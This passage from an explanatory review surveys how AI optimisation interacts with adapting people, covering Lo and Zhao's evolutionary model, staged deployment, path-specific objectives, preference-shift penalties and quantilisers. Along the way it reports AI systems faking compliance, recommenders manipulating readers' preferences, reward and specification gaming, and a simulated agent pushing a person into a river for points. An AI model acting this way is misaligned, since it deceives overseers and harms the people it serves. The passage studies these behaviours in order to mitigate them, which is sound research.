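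Others expect competition to remove harmful systems, because users will abandon them. Trivedi and colleagues answer that this works when the same parties interact repeatedly, can recognise each other and can punish bad behaviour before the damage builds up. They argue that AI often doesn't meet these conditions, since developers can retrain a system or deploy it through intermediaries that hide who is responsible.

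### A model of people and AI evolving together

Lo and Zhao use their main model to study whether AI that depends on people will evolve to help them. An AI *lineage* is a group of systems that share a design. Each copy either uses a share *c* of its resources to serve people or uses everything to make more copies. In each cycle, a failure hits the whole lineage at once with probability *p*, and the copies then need help to recover. If people prefer to restore the systems that helped them, being helpful works like insurance. The systems don't need to plan this, because lineages with the right mix of helping and non-helping copies grow faster.

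When people help only after failures, selection favours a helpful share of

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s + a)/(2s − 1)

or zero if this is negative, and 1 if it exceeds 1. Here *s*, which must be above one half, is the probability that people restore a helpful copy, and 1 − *s* the probability that they restore an unhelpful one. The AI's own ability to recover, divided by people's ability to restore it, is *a*. With p = 2% and c = 10%, the formula gives:

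| How accurately people direct their help (*s*) | AI's own recovery ability (*a*) | Helpful share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 20% |
| 90% | 0 | 8% |
| 85% | 0 | 0% |
| 100% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 100% | 0.25 | 0% |

Even the best case yields only 20%, because failures are rare compared with the cost of helping. Helpfulness disappears once the AI can do about a fifth as much as people can to restore it. People may also stop making the effort to tell helpful systems from unhelpful ones, since everyone benefits from that effort whether or not they contribute.

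Punishing systems judged unhelpful can fail if the penalty is too light or too heavy. In one example with a 10% error rate in evaluation, real compliance is the best strategy only if the penalty cuts the number of copies such a system makes by between about 12% and 56%. Misbehaviour is still worthwhile under a lighter penalty, while a heavier one harms misjudged helpful systems so much that faking compliance becomes the better strategy.

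Lo and Zhao present these thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts. Nobody knows realistic values for most of the inputs. When they drew 400,000 combinations of inputs from one set of illustrative ranges, AI was helpful enough for people to survive in the long run in only 2.4% of them. With more favourable ranges, the figure was 99.7%. The model also leaves out much of how companies choose which systems to build, and it measures AI's effect on people only through population growth.

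Selection in the model is also slow. In simulations of what happens after human control ends, the helpful share stayed at 87% or more during the first human generation, but its long-run level was between 20% and 48%. Getting close to that level typically took 12 to 45 human generations, or at least 300 years. Companies redesign their systems far sooner, so the model is weak evidence of a near-term danger. It is more useful for showing that an early measurement can look reassuring even when the long-run outcome is bad.

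### Which view holds when

The answer depends more on how long people have to respond, what they stand to gain, and what the AI is good at than on the AI's speed alone.

| Timescale and setting | What to expect | Capability that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Days to weeks, with no one trying to game the system | People are close to a fixed environment | Accuracy on the task |
| Weeks to months, on a familiar and repeated task | People adapt, but a system can often learn how | Modelling people |
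| Weeks to years, where people gain by gaming a new system | Tuning to old data can backfire | Optimising a fixed score |
| Years to decades, for skills, norms and laws | Short tests look fine and correction comes late | Reliability and persuasion |

Frequent releases make the assumption more accurate for each version, because people have less time to adapt to that version. They also make the total change easier to overlook, because a test that starts afresh with each release uses people already changed by earlier versions as its baseline.

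## Which methods keep optimisation safe when people respond?

One method is to try a policy on some people and see how they respond before giving it to everyone. For example, a developer who releases new versions often can keep a randomly chosen group of users on an old one, as a comparison group that later versions haven't changed. Other methods change what people gain by responding, remove the AI's reward for changing people, or limit how hard it optimises.

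### Small randomised deployments

In a randomised deployment, a developer gives a new policy to a random sample of users and leaves the rest on the old one. Because the groups are chosen at random, a difference between them that is too large to be luck must come from the policy, including how people respond to it. The payment experiment in Nairobi, for example, randomly varied rewards to measure how easily people changed each habit.

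A trial of this kind can mislead if people are still responding when it ends. Suppose a new tool immediately saves its users 10 minutes per task but slowly weakens a skill, which will eventually add 15 minutes per task. If a tenth of the remaining increase occurs each month, the weaker skill adds about 4 minutes after three months, so a three-month trial shows a net saving of about 6 minutes. The net saving becomes a net loss during the eleventh month.

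The trial is also reliable only if people's responses don't depend on how many others have the policy. Suppose each user has a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering a way to cheat the system, and anyone who finds one publishes it. A trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of turning one up, but among a million users, someone will almost certainly find one.

In a randomised trial, the two groups can affect each other. If a ride-hailing company tests a pricing rule on half the drivers in a city, the other half compete for the same passengers, so any effect the rule has on both halves equally won't show up as a difference between them. The company could randomise whole cities instead, but it would have fewer units to compare, and the trial would still miss a national regulator's response.

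A small trial therefore can't show people's full response to a capable system in wide use. Trivedi and colleagues consider that response impossible to observe in advance. But a small trial can still rule out policies that do badly even with few users.

### Slower and staged releases

A staged release extends a policy to, say, 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone, with a pause after each step. The pauses let the developer detect some effects of scale before they reach everyone.

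Staged release works best if harm grows gradually with the number of users. Suppose restaurants start overbooking once more than 15% of their reservations are ones that booking agents made and nobody intends to use. A stage that raised the share to 10% would look harmless, but the next would take it past 15% and start the overbooking. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that the timing and scale of a deployment can affect whether it tips a society into a worse equilibrium. Going back to the previous stage may not undo that.

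Each pause also has to last as long as people's slowest response that matters. For the tool that weakens a skill, that is at least eleven months. Few companies would wait that long while competitors release a new model every few months.

Slower updates give people time to adjust to each version, so the developer measures something closer to their full response. But the system also adapts to people more slowly, and in some models fast adaptation leaves both sides better off. The case for slower updates rests on mathematical models and simulations, so they are still only a proposal for protecting people's skills and habits.

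### Evaluation with people who adapt

Developers can also build people's responses into their tests. Trivedi and colleagues call an evaluation *static* if every policy faces the same test situations, and *dynamic* if the situations depend on the policy because the other side adapts to it. Adding more kinds of tasks broadens a static evaluation but doesn't make it dynamic.

A dynamic evaluation with human participants could bring the same people back for many sessions, let them share tricks, and pay them for gaming the system if real users would benefit from doing so. The developer would then compare the late sessions with the early ones. The study in which drivers met an autonomous car 36 times used part of this design and revealed a loss of influence that a test of the first few encounters would have missed. If participants supervise an AI, the developer can plant errors to see what they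 miss.

Trivedi and colleagues list several requirements for such tests. The counterparts must adapt strategically, in ways that match what happens after deployment. The designers must also say what kind of outcome they are measuring and make scores comparable between systems. No existing approach meets all of these requirements, according to the paper, and evaluations of dangerous capabilities typically use scripted counterparts.

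Versions of a system are especially hard to compare when the testers are people. Someone who has spent weeks learning to game one version brings that experience to the next, so each version needs new participants. Even a long study with paid volunteers can't reproduce how a profession or a legislature would respond.

### Rules that reward real improvement

Designers can try to make improvement the easiest way to do well, instead of predicting how people will game a rule. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018), Kleinberg and Raghavan study people who put their effort into whatever raises their score most.

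For example, suppose a school grades pupils on an exam and homework, and an hour of each activity earns the following marks:

| Activity | Exam | Homework |
|---|---|---|
| Studying | 3 | 2 |
| Memorising past papers | 4 | 0 |
| Copying homework | 0 | 4 |

If the exam has weight *w* and homework has weight 1 − *w*, an hour of studying is worth 3w + 2(1 − w) = w + 2. Memorising is worth 4w, and copying is worth 4(1 − w). Studying is therefore the best use of time if *w* is between 0.4 and about 0.67. With equal weights, an hour of studying is worth 2.5, and an hour of memorising or copying is worth 2.

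Now suppose pupils find better tricks, so that memorising earns 6 exam marks an hour and copying earns 5 homework marks. They can get the same marks as from an hour's study with 30 minutes of memorising and 24 minutes of copying. No choice of weights will make studying worthwhile, because the tricks take less time. The school has to change what it measures, perhaps by setting questions that don't resemble past papers.

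Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if some reasonable scoring rule can encourage a particular kind of effort, a simple weighted sum can too. Designers can therefore use a simple formula, but they need to know what each kind of effort produces.

They also need to know which features are *causal*, meaning that changing the feature changes the outcome. Buying books that nobody reads doesn't improve a child's results at school. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it *causal Goodhart* when a proxy and a goal rise together in past data but raising the proxy doesn't raise the goal. A school might instead reward parents for reading with their children, but that would help only if the reading itself improves results. Records of existing families may not show whether it does, because parents who read more with their children may differ in other ways.

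Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) prove in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* that any procedure for designing classifiers that encourage improvement has to solve a causal inference problem. A randomised trial could help, for instance by offering some families reading support and comparing their children's results with those of children in the other families.

A causal feature gives no protection if people can fake the measurement. Higher income may make a borrower more likely to repay, but a lender that relies on unverified statements of income only rewards people for exaggerating. For ratings and other feedback, strategyproof rules ensure that people gain nothing by exaggerating.

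People also have to understand what will help them. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends this work to people who may not fully know the rule or how the features affect each other, like those in Nairobi who hadn't seen the formula.

These methods are still mostly theoretical. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023), which studies cases where changing a feature can also change the outcome, describes the wider literature as "far from being applicable in real social settings".

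### Objectives that leave out changes in preferences

The next two methods limit what the AI gains by changing people. The first is the work of Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. It starts from a causal diagram, which for a news recommender has two paths from the AI's action to its reward:

- recommendation → article on the screen → clicks
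- recommendation → reader's preferences → clicks

A recommender can gain clicks by matching a reader's preferences or by changing them. An ordinary objective counts both kinds of click, so the recommender has an incentive to change preferences whenever that brings more clicks. A *path-specific objective* removes this incentive by scoring each recommendation by the clicks it would get if the reader's preferences developed as they would under some default action.

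Suppose a recommender shows a reader one article a week for two weeks. The reader has a 60% chance of clicking on a balanced article and a 50% chance of clicking on an angry one. But seeing an angry article in the first week, whether or not they click on it, raises their chance of clicking on an angry one in the second week to 80%.

| | Two balanced articles | Two angry articles |
|---|---|---|
| Expected clicks, ordinary objective | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 |
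| Expected clicks, path-specific objective | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

The ordinary objective favours the angry articles, while the path-specific one favours the balanced articles. If the reader comes to like angry articles for some other reason, the recommender can still respond to the new taste.

Farquhar and colleagues call preferences *delicate* if it is hard to say what they should be and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing them. Their method avoids having to specify good preferences. It still requires a default, and they suggest three:

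- assume that preferences stay as they are now;
- use a rule for how preferences usually change;
- simulate how preferences would change under a trusted policy, such as random recommendations.

The last option is the most principled but needs a good model of people. Experiments alone can't generally measure these path-specific effects over more than one step, because nobody can observe a reader who sees one set of articles while their preferences develop as if they had seen another.

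Assuming that preferences stay the same is simpler, but the assumption can become outdated. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, a therapy chatbot is trained on the preferences of a user, Charlie, who at first approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. The chatbot encourages these patterns, even though he might later have come to question them. A path-specific objective would remove the incentive to keep Charlie as he is, but the chatbot's encouragement could still have that effect.

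Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, an agent could earn 1 point by taking a long path to an ice cream, or 10 by pushing a person into a river and taking a shorter path. An ordinary agent pushed the person. An agent with a path-specific objective took the long path, but took the shorter path if the person had ended up in the river by accident.

The second simulation used the news site that Krueger and colleagues built. All three defaults slowed the change in readers' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Preferences still changed because readers in this simulation grow more interested in whatever they see. Even random recommendations affect them, and accurate ones affect them more because they repeat the same topics.

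The method is therefore safe only if preferences are also *stable*, meaning they are unlikely to change for the worse unless something is trying to change them. Farquhar and colleagues say that one example can show that a system is unstable, but that stability seems hard to prove. They describe a case where the content a user finds most interesting also happens to radicalise them. Agreeable chatbots pose a similar problem if people reward agreement for its own sake.

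### Penalties for shifting preferences

A penalty can also discourage side effects, because it applies whether or not the AI gains from the change. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to predict, before deployment, how a new recommender would change people's preferences. The method trains a model on records of what people saw and chose, then uses it to simulate their preferences under the new recommender.

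They don't try to define good preferences either. They choose two "safe" reference points, which are a person's initial preferences and those the person would have developed with random recommendations. The penalised recommender then maximises the sum of three scores for the items people choose:

score by current preferences + score by initial preferences + score by preferences under random recommendations

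A recommender that wins people over to something they would otherwise have disliked does well on the first score and badly on the other two. The table gives the results for recommenders that planned ahead, and its last column covers those trained on the learned model of users instead of on the simulated users.

| | No penalty | Penalty | Penalty, trained on the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score by current preferences | 7.49 | 5.28 | 5.48 |
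| Score by initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 | 5.61 |
| Score by preferences under random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 | 4.43 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 | 15.52 |

A recommender trained on the learned model did almost as well as one trained on the simulated users. The model overestimated the total for the recommender without a penalty, giving 8.91 instead of 6.33, but it still ranked the recommenders with and without a penalty correctly.

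The penalised recommender was trained to maximise the total, so the rise in the total shows that the training worked, not that people would be better off. The penalty also lowered the score based on current preferences by about 30%, which a company that depends on engagement might not accept.

The researchers simulated all the users and designed the simulation to reward manipulating them. The method assumes that designers know how people choose given their preferences, although it still performed well when this assumption was somewhat wrong. It also needs records from varied recommenders, because a new recommender may put people in situations that the old ones never created.

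Another drawback of a penalty is that it applies to any departure from the reference points, so a music service that helped someone discover jazz could lose points. The researchers acknowledge that the penalty will count against some harmless changes, and that relying on initial preferences alone would reward a system for keeping people the same.

### Choosing good actions instead of the best one

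An AI can also optimise less hard. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantiliser*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises the idea. A quantiliser starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a human would take, and ranks them by their expected score on a proxy. It then picks at random from the best fraction *q*, such as the top 10% when *q* = 0.1.

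Let D(a) be the probability of action *a* in the trusted distribution, Q(a) the probability that the quantiliser picks it, and c(a) ≥ 0 its hidden cost. Dropping the lower 90% of actions makes each remaining one at most ten times as likely, so in general Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. Therefore

quantiliser's expected cost = Σ_a Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ_a D(a) × c(a)

If the trusted actions have an expected harm of 0.01 and q = 0.1, the quantiliser's expected harm is at most 0.1. The expected harm from an AI that always picks the top-scoring action has no such limit, because that action may be one a human would almost never take.

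The bound holds only if c(a) is the same on both sides of the inequality, which may not be true when people respond to the policy. Suppose a shop's staff refund 10% of requests immediately and check the rest, and checking catches every false claim. Of the requests they refund immediately, 10% are false, and each of these costs the shop 1. Immediate refunds score highest on customer satisfaction, so a quantiliser with q = 0.1 grants them every time. Customers soon notice, and if they then make more false claims, c(a) rises for immediate refunds.

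| | Staff | Quantiliser, customers unchanged | Quantiliser, customers respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests refunded immediately | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| False claims among them | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Expected cost per request | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The middle column is at the bound, and the last is six times the bound. An immediate refund costs 0.1 on average when staff grant it occasionally, but 0.6 when everyone expects it. The designers could use 6/q in place of 1/q if they knew that people's responses could multiply costs by at most six, but they would need to know the response rule to establish that.

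Treating a whole policy as one action, whose cost includes people's response to it, could also restore the original bound. The trusted distribution would then have to consist of policies whose average cost was known to be low after people had adapted. Few organisations have tried enough policies for long enough to know that.

MIRI also notes that quantilisers do poorly in repeated games. With q = 0.1, a particular sequence of three separate choices can become 1,000 times as likely as under the trusted distribution. If the harm from each choice simply adds up, the total is at most ten times what it would be under that distribution. But customers learn from patterns, such as three immediate refunds in a row, and the resulting harm can exceed that limit.

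A commenter on *When to use quantilization* raised a related concern about a school that picks teachers at random from those above a performance threshold. This works if only a limited amount of the pool's measured performance is fake, but there may be no such limit if teachers exploit the metric as far as they can.

### How quantilisers perform in tests

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks, using recordings of people as the trusted distribution. In one, a pinball game, a player can score by trapping the ball between two bumpers instead of playing properly. In all three, the quantilisers did better on the true objective than agents that maximised the proxy.

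A quantiliser that used only the top 1% made a one-legged robot hop much better than an agent that simply imitated the recordings did. In pinball and a driving task, quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation, although pinball was the only task in which the theory guaranteed a limit on the harm.

Carey also shows that the guarantee fails if an action's hidden effects can be enormously good as well as enormously bad. The two may cancel out in the trusted distribution, but a quantiliser might keep the bad effects and lose the good ones, so only imitation has a guarantee in that case.

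*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) tested the idea in a grid containing one square that displayed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. A standard learning algorithm spent almost all its time on that square. A quantilising agent earned a similar displayed reward and a much higher true reward, though its results varied more. Neither study included people who could respond to the agent, so neither tested the situation in which the bound fails.

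Developers of language models use looser limits, such as a penalty for moving away from the model's initial behaviour (a KL penalty). This limits the average change but doesn't cap how much more likely a single action can become. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent work leaves the penalty out.

Another method, *best-of-N*, generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. No answer can become more than N times as likely as under the original model, so best-of-10 has the same bound as a quantiliser with q = 0.1. The bound weakens as N grows. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) finds that plain best-of-N can still exploit errors in the score, and proposes a version that avoids answers the original model would rarely give.

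*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that weaker optimisation doesn't make an unreliable reward reliable. This also applies when the reward is based on people's responses. If reviewers have stopped reading what they approve, their approval is a poor signal even if the AI optimises for it only weakly.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that general-purpose AI needs a firm limit on optimisation, because nobody can tell in advance when a proxy will start to do harm. They leave out AI's effects on its own environment, which they consider too poorly understood to include. Those effects are another reason for caution, because the point at which a proxy becomes harmful can move as people adapt. People may also adapt less when optimisation is limited, because an AI that behaves much like a person gives them less to adapt to.

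### Help timed to keep people's attention

An AI can also plan for people's responses in order to help them. If a car warns its driver about every wall when parking at home, the driver may learn to ignore the warnings. *When not to help* (Steyvers and Mayer, 2025) models an assistant that stays silent when it isn't needed so that people will listen to its useful advice.

In this model, *engagement* is the probability that a person follows the AI's advice. It falls by 30% each time the advice turns out to be unnecessary. It rises by 30% of the gap to 1 when advice prevents a mistake, or when the person makes a mistake without it. The person always succeeds at familiar tasks but gets only 30% of unfamiliar ones right without advice.

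Five unnecessary pieces of advice reduce engagement from 1 to 0.7^5, or about 0.17. If an unfamiliar task comes next, the person follows the advice 17% of the time and otherwise has a 30% chance of success, so their overall chance of success is 0.17 + 0.83 × 0.3, or about 42%. If the AI had stayed silent during the familiar tasks, it would have been 100%.

The AI can't observe a person's engagement directly, so it estimates engagement from their successes and mistakes. In a simulation of 100 decisions, with familiar and unfamiliar tasks alternating in blocks of 20, people were right 91% of the time with well-timed advice, 85% with constant advice and 77% with none. Well-timed advice beats constant advice only if people do well enough on familiar tasks without help. When they got only 80% of those tasks right alone, the best plan was to advise every time.

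Steyvers and Mayer haven't tested the model on people. It also assumes that the advice is never wrong and that people can tell whether they would have succeeded without it. Following the advice is therefore always right in the model, but users of an AI that makes mistakes sometimes need to reject its advice. Tuning a system with this model could increase the overreliance that already weakens supervision.

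Timed assistance also conflicts with path-specific objectives. The assistant stays silent because its silence affects the person's engagement, which later affects its reward. A path-specific objective that treated engagement as delicate would remove this reason for staying silent. Designers who use both methods have to decide which changes in people an AI may plan for. A driver's attention to warnings seems a reasonable choice, because the driver and the designer both want fewer collisions. The time someone spends on a news site is harder to justify, because the company can gain from it when the reader does not.
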